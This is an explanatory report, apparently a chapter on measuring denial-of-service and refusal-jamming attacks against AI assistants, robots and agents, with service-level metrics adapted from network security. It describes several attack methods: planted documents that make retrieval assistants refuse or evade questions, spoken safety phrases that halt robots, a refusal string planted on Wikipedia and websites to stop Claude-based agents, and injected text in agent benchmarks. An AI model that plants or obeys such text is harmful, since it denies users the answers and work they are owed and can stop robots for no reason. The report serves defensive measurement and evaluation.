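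Two existing defences, one that randomly alters the input and one that adds protective text, reduced the rejection rate to about 40% at best. They also weakened the filters, which caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones when there was no attack.

Attackers already use false alarms against security tools. ESET found malicious code carrying text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse it. Cohen (2026) warns in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a scanner would let such a file through if it treated a refusal as "nothing found".

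### Robots that stop for a false warning

In the robot study described earlier, Steinberg and Gal tested four models that process images and text. At each decision, the model received a picture of a room, a transcript of nearby speech and its current task, and chose from 25 actions. The attacker could add only a few words of ordinary safety language to the transcript. In practice, an attacker might need only a cheap hidden speaker to do this.

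Plain orders to stop worked better than most descriptions of a hazard. Repeating a phrase helped little and sometimes made it less effective, while using two different phrases was often much more effective. With Qwen3-VL-32B, one phrase stopped the robot in 70% of cases, the same phrase twice in 46%, and two different phrases in 90%.

Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence. Suppose the chance of a real hazard is 1%, and each warning is five times as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't. One warning raises the chance to about 5%, and two independent warnings raise it to about 20%. If one speaker played both, the second should raise the chance almost no further, but the models can't tell this from the transcript. The models' written reasoning fits this account, though it doesn't prove that they decide this way.

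The 98.3% halt rate mentioned earlier came from Gemini-3-Flash after three different phrases at a single decision. The paper's introduction attributes it to long conversations, but the highest rate for long conversations in the results table is 87%.

A robot can also fail without stopping, so Steinberg and Gal define a Disruption Success Rate (DSR), the share of trials in which the model chooses any disruptive action that doesn't advance the task:

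$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\text{stops} + \text{false alerts} + \text{needless acknowledgements}}{\text{all trials}}$$

A false alert calls a person to deal with a hazard that doesn't exist. In a needless acknowledgement, the robot replies to the warning instead of taking the next step in its task, and if it keeps doing this it is stuck in a loop. The table covers the five most effective phrases and compares a system prompt that treats audio as trustworthy with one that treats all audio as unreliable.

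| Model | Trusting prompt: stopped | Trusting prompt: DSR | Sceptical prompt: stopped | Sceptical prompt: DSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 77% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45% | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 96% | 10% | 98% |

The sceptical prompt almost ended hard stops for Qwen3-VL-32B, but the model spent 88% of trials acknowledging the warning and explaining that it wouldn't act on it. It often did this without an attack too, and Steinberg and Gal put the attack's own contribution at 31.5 percentage points. (That implies a DSR of 66.5% without an attack, although they say elsewhere that the model's maximum is 59.8%.)

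They conclude that defences change the form of the disruption rather than removing it. The table supports this for Qwen3-VL-32B and partly for GPT-5-Nano, but disruption of Gemini-3-Flash fell from 77% to 5%. The evidence for their claim is stronger in four-turn conversations, where all four models had a DSR between 31% and 79% with the sceptical prompt.

In their robot experiments, Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-32B whose safety training had been removed by editing its weights. Across a wider set of phrases and prompts, it stopped in 14.5% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the original. At least in this model, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training.

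### Why refusals go unnoticed

Assistants refuse some ordinary questions even when nobody is attacking them. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro wouldn't say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit content. A user who has seen a few such refusals has little reason to suspect an attack when another occurs.

Refusals can also sound plausible. When a planted document stopped Llama-2 7B from answering how many seasons the television series *Goliath* had, the model replied that its sources covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons. It then apologised and offered to help with anything else.

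A refusal is harder to check than a false figure because it gives the user nothing to compare with another source. If the assistant says the documents don't contain the answer, someone has to read them to disprove it, which is the work the user wanted the assistant to do.

Counting refusals misses some of these attacks. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that lead an assistant to discuss a question fluently without answering it. For instance, when asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the assistant cites conflicting accounts and commits to none. Across three datasets and three small, older models, between 80% and 98% of replies were uninformative in this way, and a standard classifier found almost no refusals among them. Users would probably blame gaps in the documents for the missing answers.

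A case from Wikipedia shows that a missing answer can take a long time to trace, even for people who know something is wrong. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. But Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone could plant the string in material Claude would read. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later request failed too. A note planted in ChatGPT's memory can similarly disrupt later conversations.

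According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, editors discovered in March 2026 that a Wikipedia account belonged to an AI agent built on Claude. One of them posted the string, and the agent stopped responding. After the agent returned, an editor tried the string again, but it had no effect because the operator had changed the agent's code. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports only that the string didn't work, omitting the successful first attempt.

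*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog that names the agent as its author, describes the failure from the operator's side. Each time the agent fetched its Wikipedia talk page, its session ended without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so the operator first removed its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, and finding the cause took twelve hours, a figure nobody outside has confirmed. The fix was to replace the string before it reached the model and to clear the history that already contained it.

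The string also appeared on ordinary websites. Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-generated spam, put it on every page of his site, and Claude then ended conversations in which it read those pages. A site owner may reasonably want to turn AI systems away, but a user who asked Claude about one of Aphyr's posts lost the conversation through no fault of their own. Frichette reports that Anthropic had changed Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer worked.

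### The cost of less caution

Defences against jamming can restore answers, but it is hard to do this without creating other problems. Shafran and colleagues tried rewording each question before retrieval, which reduced jamming to between 2% and 16%. But when there was no attack, rewording lost the answers to between 5% and 14% of questions, depending on the model, though it gained answers to 6% to 10%. In one case, it turned an English question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model replied about Passover.

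Screening documents is less disruptive when the planted text looks strange. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

$$\text{ppl}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1 in 16, the perplexity would be 16. Genuine documents averaged 15.9 in the 2024 tests and the optimised texts averaged 290.6, so a threshold could separate them. But when Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, it didn't reduce refusals at all. Perplexity filtering also gives little protection against fluent documents like those in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, where it did barely better than chance on Natural Questions.

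Another approach is to train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material. With one such method, SecAlign, the optimised texts jammed 5% to 20% of a small set of questions, compared with 25% to 60% without it. Shafran and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may also ignore legitimate instructions. For example, a user may ask an assistant to follow the steps in an attached guide.

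The opposite mistake is to make the assistant answer regardless of what its sources contain. InstructRAG, a defence that changes how the model uses retrieved text, reduced refusals caused by planted instructions from 85% to 7% in tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues. It did much less against attacks that plant a false answer, one of which still succeeded 57% of the time, down from 62%. Users may therefore get an answer instead of a refusal, but an attacker can still make that answer false. A false answer can be worse than a refusal, as the earlier comparison of availability and integrity suggested.

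TrustRAG, which also filters out suspicious documents, reduced the success rate of both kinds of attack to 6% or less. But it lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 82% under an attack that had failed even without a defence.

A robot that ignores too much can injure someone. The sceptical prompt that prevented most hard stops also cut the response rate for genuine hazards to below 7% in all four models. Steinberg and Gal recommend keeping the decision about which warnings to heed out of the prompt, for example by checking who is speaking before the words reach the model, or by giving the robot a separate safety mechanism that doesn't depend on a language model. They haven't tested either, and a voice check would need an exception for a stranger who shouts because a child is in the way.

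## Service levels taken from network security

Slow replies, cut-off replies and refusals show up differently in an operator's records, and no single measure captures all of them. Researchers studying floods of network traffic had the same problem about twenty years ago. Some measured an attack by lost data packets, others by delay, speed or the share of a link that hostile traffic occupied, and the results often disagreed. In *Accurately Measuring Denial of Service in Simulation and Testbed Experiments*, Mirkovic, Hussain and colleagues measured attacks more directly, by checking whether the service was good enough for each thing a user tried to do.

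The effect of packet loss depends on the application. Losing 10% of packets ruins a phone call but hardly matters to a DNS lookup, which finds the numerical address behind a website's name. Measuring the share of a link's traffic that is legitimate can also make a bad defence look good. A defence that drops all the hostile traffic and 90% of the legitimate traffic looks perfect, because everything that remains is legitimate. Similarly, an operator who counted only the attacks that got through would see no fault in a filter that kept every planted document out of an assistant, along with most of the harmless ones.

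### Conversations and transactions

Mirkovic and colleagues define a conversation as all the packets that a user's machine and a server exchange to provide one service at a given time. A transaction is a part of the conversation that completes a task the user notices and cares about, such as loading one web page. Mirkovic, Reiher and colleagues explained why the smaller unit matters in the first version of the work, *Measuring Denial Of Service* (October 2006). If a user downloads 100 files one after another and the last download fails, the user has lost only one file, and it would be wrong to call the whole session a failure.

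Each kind of application has its own limits, and a transaction fails if it misses any one of them. These are the main limits for five of the applications:

| Application | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Web page | No more than 4 s before the first data or between parts; 60 s in all; some data must arrive |
| Voice call | One-way delay under 150 ms; under 3% loss; delay varies by less than 50 ms |
| Remote terminal | Typed characters appear within 250 ms |
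| File transfer | No more than 10 s between parts; at most three times the normal duration |
| Email between servers | 4 hours |

Most of the limits come from 3GPP, a partnership of telecommunications standards bodies, and the rest from research on users. Web pages have two time limits because people tolerate a longer wait if the page appears piece by piece. File transfers have a relative limit because large files take longer than small ones. The rule that some data must arrive was a late addition. Without it, a connection that closed immediately without delivering anything could count as a success, much as an empty reply from an assistant does if the operator checks only the response time.

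### Counting requests that never started

The obvious failure rate divides the failed transactions by all the transactions during the attack. That understates the damage when a user or program waits for one reply before sending the next request, because slow replies leave time for fewer requests. Mirkovic and colleagues therefore calculate the failed-transaction rate as

$$\text{FTR} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{attack}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

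where S is the number of successful transactions during the attack and N is the number that would have started in the same period without it. Suppose a user normally opens 60 pages in ten minutes. During an attack the user gets round to opening only 12, and six of them load properly. The obvious rate is 50%, but the user has lost 54 of the 60 pages, which is 90%.

In the network experiments, only the chat and remote-terminal programs worked through requests one at a time, as people do. When Mirkovic and colleagues let volunteers browse a site that was sometimes under attack, those with no attack clicked on an average of 10.2 pages, while those facing the heaviest attack clicked on 6.2 before giving up.

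Four further measures build on these results. DoS-hist (DoS stands for denial of service) is a chart of the failed-transaction rate for each application side by side. DoS-level combines the bars into a weighted average:

$$\text{DoS-level} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{FTR}_k$$

The 2006 paper warns against using it to compare defences unless everyone agrees on the weights, since someone could choose weights that favour any defence. QoS-degrade (QoS means quality of service) describes how badly a failed transaction missed its limit. With a measured delay d and a limit t, it is

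$$\text{QoS-degrade} = \frac{d-t}{t}$$

so a page whose first data takes 12 seconds, against a limit of 4, scores 2. If a transaction misses several limits, the largest value counts. Mirkovic and colleagues note that some users may find a score below 1 acceptable. The failure ratio is the share of transactions in progress during a given second that will eventually fail. It shows how quickly a defence takes effect, although researchers can calculate it only after the transactions have ended.

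### Floods that single measures missed

Mirkovic and colleagues ran their main experiments on an isolated test network, with about 100 transactions per application during a 1,300-second attack. Every transaction succeeded when there was no attack.

In one experiment, a flood at 80% of a link's capacity caused only 8% to 20% of web transactions to fail, compared with about half of chat transactions and every voice call. The flood's share of the link was the same in each case, so it could not have predicted these differences. The failure rate alone would also have been misleading, because voice calls to the network under attack missed their limits by only about 15%, while failed file transfers, DNS lookups and remote-terminal sessions had service 10 to 100 times worse than required.

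The other experiment was a SYN flood. To open a connection, two computers exchange three short messages, and the server sets aside memory after the first. In a SYN flood, the attacker keeps sending first messages without finishing the exchange, until the server has no memory left for anyone else. The flood used 18% of the bandwidth, and every web transaction failed until, halfway through, the researchers switched on a defence that makes the server wait for the complete exchange before it sets memory aside. The failed-transaction rate for the whole attack was around 50%, which doesn't show the drop from 100% to zero that the failure ratio shows.

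The attacks also harmed applications they didn't target. When the 2006 experiments sent a SYN flood to a web server, encrypted file transfers on the same machine slowed badly because the processor was too busy handling hostile packets to do the encryption. The slowdown disappeared with a file-transfer program that didn't encrypt, so the result depended on the particular combination of software as much as on the attack. Charting each application separately reveals such side effects.

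### Whether users agreed

Limits taken from standards documents might not match what users find unacceptable. In 2007 Mirkovic and colleagues asked volunteers to browse copies of 21 Wikipedia pages and rate how fast each one loaded, from "unacceptable" to "excellent". Some volunteers faced a heavy flood, some a light one, some a SYN flood and some no attack. The attacks came in 30-second bursts so that the same person would see both good and bad service. The researchers collected 808 valid clicks from 100 people.

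The test's result, success or failure, matched the user's judgment in 728 cases, or 90%. About half of the mismatches were pages that failed the test because a picture loaded late or not at all, which some users didn't mind.

That figure also needs a baseline, because users rated only 167 of the 808 clicks unacceptable. A rule that called every click a success would have matched their ratings 79% of the time. The finer quality score, sorted into the same four grades the users chose from, matched their ratings on only 54.5% of clicks, or 84% if "excellent" and "mostly OK" count as one grade, even though the researchers had tuned the boundaries between grades on those ratings. Volunteers under the light flood also rated the service slightly higher than those under no attack. The test is decent evidence that limits on each transaction can separate acceptable web pages from unacceptable ones.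 It didn't cover voice calls, file transfers or the other applications, and the volunteers judged only speed.

### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Companies that run online services have their own terms for this problem. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its book on reliability engineering, distinguishes three that people often confuse. A service level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that the service answers within a second. A service level objective is a target for that quantity, such as 99%. A service level agreement is a contract that sets consequences, such as a refund, for missing a target. Google has no such agreement with the public for its search engine, but an outage still harms the company.

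An error budget is the amount of failure an objective allows. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it can fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

Such budgets can hide an attack with a narrow target. Suppose those 3 million requests are questions to an assistant, 1,500 of them concern ACME, and a planted document makes the assistant refuse all 1,500. The service still succeeds on 99.95% of requests, well within its objective, but nobody can get an answer about ACME. A chart like DoS-hist, with topics in place of applications, would show one bar at 100%.

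Google recommends calculating an indicator as good events divided by all events, which leaves open what counts as good. Its worked example, a mobile game, counts only responses with a server-error code as failures. That rule would count an assistant's refusals and truncated replies as successes. Google also describes a quality indicator, the share of responses delivered undegraded, and a correctness indicator, which engineers can test with inputs that have known correct outputs. But it says correctness usually isn't the reliability engineers' responsibility, because it often depends on the data rather than the machines. A planted document that jams an assistant causes an outage through the data, so an organisation that divides the work this way may have nobody monitoring for it.

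Averages can also hide changes in slow requests. In another of Google's examples, a typical request takes 50 milliseconds but one in twenty takes 20 times as long. The average stays the same over the day even though the response times of the slow requests change a great deal. Engineers therefore state targets as percentiles. A 99th-percentile limit of two seconds means that 99 out of 100 requests must finish within two seconds.

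### Timing a language model's reply

For language models, the usual indicators are time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT). *ECO* (2026), a paper on saving energy when serving models, defines them at the user's end of the connection:

$$\text{TTFT} = u - a, \qquad \text{TPOT} = \frac{d-u}{\max(n-1,\,1)}$$

Here a is the time when the user submits the request, u the time when the first token arrives, d the time when the reply is complete and n the number of output tokens. For a reply of at least two tokens, the completion time is

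$$d - a = \text{TTFT} + (n-1)\,\text{TPOT}$$

The best-known public targets come from MLPerf, a benchmark that hardware makers use to compare their systems. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind it, set these 99th-percentile limits for two open reasoning models in round v6.0 (a newer round, v6.1, has since followed):

| Model | Scenario | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2.0 s | 15 ms |
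| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3.0 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2.0 s | 80 ms |

Other sources are more lenient or avoid fixed numbers. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) gives a first token within 20 seconds for 99% of requests as a common target for production chatbots. *DolphinRouting* (2026) measures the delays on an almost idle server and allows ten times that delay for the first token and five times for later ones, which resembles the rule that a file transfer may take three times its normal duration. An attacker can cause far more delay under some of these targets than under others before the assistant misses them, so a claim that an assistant stayed "within target" during an attack means little unless it includes the target.

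None of these limits depends on the length of the reply. The average reply in the GPT-OSS speed test is 1,250 tokens, which takes about 103 seconds at that benchmark's server limits. The generic decoy that made o1 generate 6,580 extra reasoning tokens would add nearly nine minutes at the same speed. If the server counts hidden tokens, the reply still meets both limits. Operators therefore also need a limit on completion time. MLPerf also requires the average output length in the GPT-OSS speed test to be within 10% of a reference run. An operator could make the same comparison between live traffic and a clean baseline.

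The two indicators are better at detecting harm to other users. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, long hostile replies slightly slowed other users' later tokens, whereas filling the server's memory delayed their first token. A late first token therefore suggests a queue, and slow later tokens suggest competition for memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, points out that each indicator combines half a dozen possible causes, so these are only hints.

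Averaging the time per token over a reply hides pauses. *Tropical* (2026) describes a server that delivers 20 tokens quickly and then stalls for a second. If a 100-token reply otherwise arrives at 15 milliseconds per token, the stall raises the average only to about 25 milliseconds, far below a limit of 80. For some of its tests, *ECO* therefore also limits the gaps between individual tokens.

### Requests served within target

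Throughput counts everything that a server produces. Goodput counts only the requests that it serves within target. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) defines it for a measurement period of length |W| as

$$G = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{r}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{TTFT}_r \le S_T \,\wedge\, \text{E2E}_r \le S_E\right]$$

The sum covers the requests that arrive in that period and finish without an error. E2E is the completion time, and S_T and S_E are the limits. The bracketed expression is 1 if the request meets both limits and 0 otherwise.

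Throughput and goodput can move in opposite directions. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) sent bursts of requests to a Qwen3-8B model running on a single GPU. When the burst size rose from 8 requests to 56, total output tripled, but each reply that involved reasoning was generated at roughly half the speed. The share of these replies that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An operator monitoring only tokens per second would have seen the higher output but not the missed deadlines.

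Test traffic can distort goodput, just as serial clients distorted the failure rate. Some load-testing programs send a new request only when the previous one has finished, so an overloaded server receives less work and its delays look acceptable. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) recommends sending requests on a schedule that doesn't depend on the replies. It also warns that results from the first minutes of a test are too good, because the cache memory hasn't filled yet. A brief test of an overload attack could therefore miss the memory shortage that causes the damage.

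A goodput formula with only time limits favors bad replies, because an empty reply arrives fastest. Workato, a software company that contributed tasks to an MLPerf benchmark for agents, says the benchmark enforces accuracy at three levels so that systems cannot win by truncating their answers.

### Thresholds for four kinds of assistant

In an assistant, a transaction runs from the user's request to the final answer, including any model calls, searches and tool runs in between. It should also include repeated attempts at the same task. If a user rewords a question three times before the assistant answers, counting each message separately gives three failures and a success, although the user had one task and completed it late. Mirkovic and colleagues made a similar choice when they compared their verdicts with the volunteers' clicks, counting a page as loaded only if all its parts had succeeded.

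An operator can estimate how many tasks users would have started without the attack from the same hours in earlier weeks, or set the number in a test by replaying recorded requests at their original times. Replays work best with questions that stand alone, because a follow-up such as "What was their operating cash flow?" may make no sense after a refusal.

The table below adapts the network limits to assistants. The choices are judgements, and an operator should check them with its own users, as Mirkovic and colleagues did with web pages. Every row also requires the answer to be complete and to meet some threshold for usefulness.

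| Assistant | Start of the answer | Whole task | Origin of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without hidden reasoning | 4 s | 60 s | Web pages |
| Document search | 10 s | 60 s | File transfers for the start, web pages for the whole |
| Voice | 2 s | Three times the clean time | Voice messages for the start, file transfers for the whole |
| Long-running agent | No fixed limit, but regular reports of progress | Three times the clean time for the same task | File transfers |

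Chat with hidden reasoning doesn't fit the first row. In the tests reported by *Decision Models* (2026), the median wait for Qwen3.5 was 0.28 seconds in a fast configuration and 52 seconds with reasoning, and one reasoning request in twenty took more than 94 seconds. Many of the reasoning replies would miss a 60-second limit even without an attack, but nearly all of them finished within 156 seconds, three times the median. Even short reasoning can annoy people in conversation. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) found that models needed about four seconds of reasoning per turn to reach their best accuracy in simulated medical consultations, and calls the result sluggish.

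Service levels allow document search a longer wait before the answer begins because the software has to find and rank the documents. An NVIDIA testing tool records separate times for retrieval, ranking and the model's first token. An operator can use these times to tell a slow search from a decoy, which would delay only the model.

The 150-millisecond limit for voice comes from phone calls between two people and would be strict for a machine that has to work out an answer. The network limits allow 2 seconds for recorded voice messages, and a voice assistant seems to fall somewhere in between. In *AURAL* (2026), a speech model that wrote out its reasoning began to answer after 1.2 seconds, while one that reasoned in compressed internal states began after 0.1 seconds. Both meet the 2-second limit, but only the faster one would meet the limit for phone calls.

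### Tasks without a proper length

Applying the rule of three times the normal duration requires knowing the normal duration. When the 2006 researchers couldn't repeat a file transfer without the attack, they estimated its normal duration by dividing the size of the file by the usual transfer speed. An assistant's task has no such size. *Scepsy* (2026) describes a single workflow that took 9 to 264 seconds and made 24 to 844 calls to one of its models, depending on the input. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured ten agent applications whose runs lasted from seconds to several hours, with most of the time spent outside the language model. An agent can also run long because it fails to find a solution and keeps trying, which looks much like working on a planted puzzle from outside. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) attributes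 the slowest requests in its tests to such repeated attempts.

Engineers have suggested several targets for agents. *Autopoiesis* (2026) divides a workflow's completion time by a limit the operator commits to in advance, so any ratio above 1 is late. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that response-time percentiles are not enough when a task can grow while it runs, and proposes separate time budgets for planning, model calls, tools, checking and human help. These budgets should work fairly well against attacks, since a decoy would overrun one of them early in the task.

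*KAIROS* (2026) instead recommends a minimum number of tokens per second for each agent, on the grounds that this reflects the agent's progress. That may be reasonable when nobody is attacking, but an agent that spends an hour on a planted Sudoku generates tokens at full speed and meets the target throughout. Benchmarks based on recorded runs can also miss such attacks. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays real agents' work to count how many coding agents a system can serve at once within its targets. Because the replay fixes the steps in advance, it can't show the effect of injected text that makes an agent take more steps.

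### Waiting while the model reasons

The first data to arrive from a web page is usually part of what the user wanted, but a reasoning model's first token may be hidden, and its first visible words may be a progress note. *StreamingThinker* (2025) therefore measures the delay from the end of the user's input to the first token of the answer. This delay is the better indicator for assistants, and the thresholds in the table apply to it.

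*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a voice assistant that hides most of its delay by talking about what it is doing while it reasons. The study counts only the silence that remains. The commentary probably helps users in normal use, but a user whose assistant was working on an attacker's decoy could listen to several minutes of it without any increase in the measured silence. The network limits for remote terminals treat the echo of typed characters separately from the reply to the command. An operator can address the problem in the same way, by setting one limit for any sign that the assistant is working and another for the answer, and counting a transaction as successful only if it meets both.

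### Random replies, and late ones that are better

In the main network experiments, no transaction failed without an attack, so every failure was a result of the attack. Assistants fail some requests even when they aren't attacked. The failed-transaction rate compares successes with all requests that would have started, including those that would have failed anyway, so an operator has to report the assistant's rate without an attack beside it. The number of runs also matters because replies are partly random. If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time, a test of 100 runs will usually measure a success rate between 84% and 96%, so an attack that lowers the rate by five percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

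Delay doesn't change a file's contents, but an assistant's slow answers may be its best ones. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, with late answers replaced by an automatic rejection. At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones, measured by how much they improved on automatic rejection. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of all answers therefore gives about twice the system's actual benefit.

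A modest slowdown during an attack may therefore harm an operator more than the number of late replies suggests. If the hardest questions already take longest, they are the first to miss the limit. The operator also has to score speed and quality together for each reply, because the average for each can look fine even when the good answers are the late ones.

### No attack traffic to count

In the network experiments, hostile packets came from separate machines, began at a known time and were unrelated to legitimate users' requests. Researchers could measure how much of the link's capacity the hostile traffic used and restrict the analysis to transactions that overlapped the attack. The defence against SYN floods also relied on a difference in behaviour, since only real visitors complete the connection handshake.

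With indirect injection, the hostile text arrives inside the victim's own request, and the server processes it and the victim's question as one sequence of tokens. There is no separate attack traffic to measure or block. The attack may also have no clear beginning or end, because a document containing the text can sit in a store for months and do harm only when somebody asks about its subject. An operator usually can't tell which transactions overlapped the attack until after finding the text.

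This is manageable in a test, because the tester planted the text and knows which requests contained it, but it is harder in live traffic. The 2006 paper warned that its measures might not suit real attacks, even on networks, because they depend on recordings from both ends of the connection.

An operator can use live traffic to calculate the failure rate for each document the assistant retrieves. If the assistant normally fails one question in ten but fails 38 of the 40 for which it retrieved a particular file, somebody should read that file. The method needs enough questions, so a document that two people a month retrieve may never stand out. Such a document could still be enough for an attacker to keep one awkward fact out of the answers.

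## Measuring answer quality under attack

A service level for an assistant counts a transaction as successful only if the answer is useful. A timer can measure how fast an answer arrives, but judging whether it is useful takes a person, a test or another model. All three make mistakes, and an attack can change how often.

### Four levels of scoring

The table lists four ways to score a reply and, for each, a bad reply to the ACME question that would still pass.

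| Level | What it checks | A bad reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The reply offers some answer | The cash flow for the wrong year |
| Correct | The answer matches a known reference | The right figure, lost in three pages about something else |
| Task completed | Tests, or the final state of files and accounts, show that the work is done | A saved report that contains the figure but that nobody can follow |
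| Graded helpfulness | A person or model rates the reply on a scale or against another reply | A long, polished discussion that never gives the figure |

Checking only whether an assistant responds is easy and needs no reference answer, but it can't detect an attack that makes answers wrong. *DIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, therefore reports both the share of runs in which the agent picks any item from a list and the share in which the item meets the user's conditions. Planted text can lower the second rate without changing the first.

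Checking correctness needs a reference answer and software that can find the answer in the reply, and that software can fail. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a way to train models to ignore injected instructions. It also examines 46 maths problems that the original model had solved and the retrained model had apparently got wrong. In 12 cases, about a quarter, the new answer was correct, but the scorer had failed to extract it or had rejected its format. Another 20 replies ended with the answer to an unrelated problem, 10 were incomplete, and only 4 contained a reasoning error.

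For agents, the usual measure is whether they completed the task, but the definition of "completed" varies. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) counts a task as done if the agent used every tool the task requires. This check is easy to automate, but an agent that queries the right database for the wrong company would pass.

Of the four measures, only graded helpfulness gives credit for a partly useful reply, such as a range when the user wanted an exact figure. But an average hides how the damage is spread across replies. If the average rating falls from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5, every reply may be slightly worse, or 15 in 100 may have dropped from 5 to 1. Only the second pattern looks like an outage, so an operator should also report the share of replies below a fixed rating.

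### Scoring a jammed assistant

Shafran and colleagues scored their jamming attacks only on whether the assistant answered. They included only questions it could answer before the attack, which excluded between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions, depending on the model, dataset and retrieval method.

The jamming rate can vary greatly depending on which questions are counted. In one setting, Llama-3.1 8B answered 49 of 100 questions before the attack, and the planted documents jammed 73% of those, or about 36% of all the questions. Counting every unanswered question as jammed would have given a rate of about 87%, assuming the 51 questions that failed before the attack still failed. The 73% figure is the right measure of the attack's strength, while the 36% figure better describes what users lost.

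If replies vary from run to run, some of the questions kept because they succeeded once would fail on a second clean run. The planted document also pushes a genuine one out of the results. Shafran and colleagues checked for this by retrieving four genuine documents instead of five, with nothing planted. Llama-2 7B then failed on 10% of the questions it had answered before, Mistral 7B on 5% and Vicuna 7B on none. A planted document that contained only the user's question, with no jamming text, stopped Llama-2 7B from answering 17% to 20% of questions. The optimised text stopped it on roughly 60%, so most, but not all, of the effect came from that text.

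The judge model (a language model that scores another model's replies) was GPT-4 Turbo. It received the question and the reply and had to judge, yes or no, whether the reply answered the question, regardless of correctness. For example, its instructions counted a reply that OpenAI has no chief executive as an answer to the question of who runs the company. A reply that gave an answer but said it couldn't be confirmed also counted.

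The judge sometimes misclassified a refusal as an answer. One reply began "I don't know" and then named two singers who had performed the song in question, and the judge marked it as answered. Shafran and colleagues therefore added string matching, which searched for the exact words "I don't know" because the assistant was instructed to use them when it couldn't answer. String matching alone would have missed the many refusals phrased in other ways. It can also count a usable answer as a refusal, since "I don't know the exact day, but it was in May 1998" is enough to answer some questions.

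### Why similarity scores failed

A simpler method would compare each reply with a known answer and a known refusal, and see which is closer. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

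A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Shafran and colleagues found that the *Goliath* refusal described earlier scored 0.78 against the clean answer and 0.34 against the refusal the attacker wanted. Anyone who relied on these scores would have recorded a clear refusal as an answer.

This is probably because embeddings mostly reflect the subject of a text. The refusal mentions *Goliath*, Amazon and seasons, as the real answer does, while the target was a stock sentence about insufficient context. In both datasets, jammed and unjammed replies overlapped so much that neither score, nor any weighted sum of the two, separated them.

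### Completing tasks with and without an attack

For agents, the standard measures come from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. This benchmark gives an agent 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and a workplace chat program, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 attacked cases. It reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
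- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

For agents, the loss L from the counterfactual test is benign utility minus utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues read utility under attack as a form of robustness to denial of service. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility fell from 78% without an attack to 51% under attack, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 50%. Command R+ barely changed, at 25% in both conditions, because it could do few of the tasks even without an attack. For this reason, *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compares each model with its own clean result rather than with other models.

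AgentDojo's attacks try to hijack the agent, so any loss of service is a side effect. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested texts meant only to make the agent stop, including a plain request, insults, a Captcha puzzle and a warning that the material was illegal. None derailed the agent more effectively than the hijacking text. This suggests that results from hijacking benchmarks are a fair guide to loss of service, though the texts were simple and the test is from 2024.

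In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used newer models and longer tasks. Their agents worked on 40 tasks, such as fixing or deploying software, while reading files and program output that contained injected text. A judge model scored each run, and automated tests checked the result. The table shows the share of tasks completed by each method.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Judge, clean | Judge, attacked | Tests, clean | Tests, attacked |
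|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
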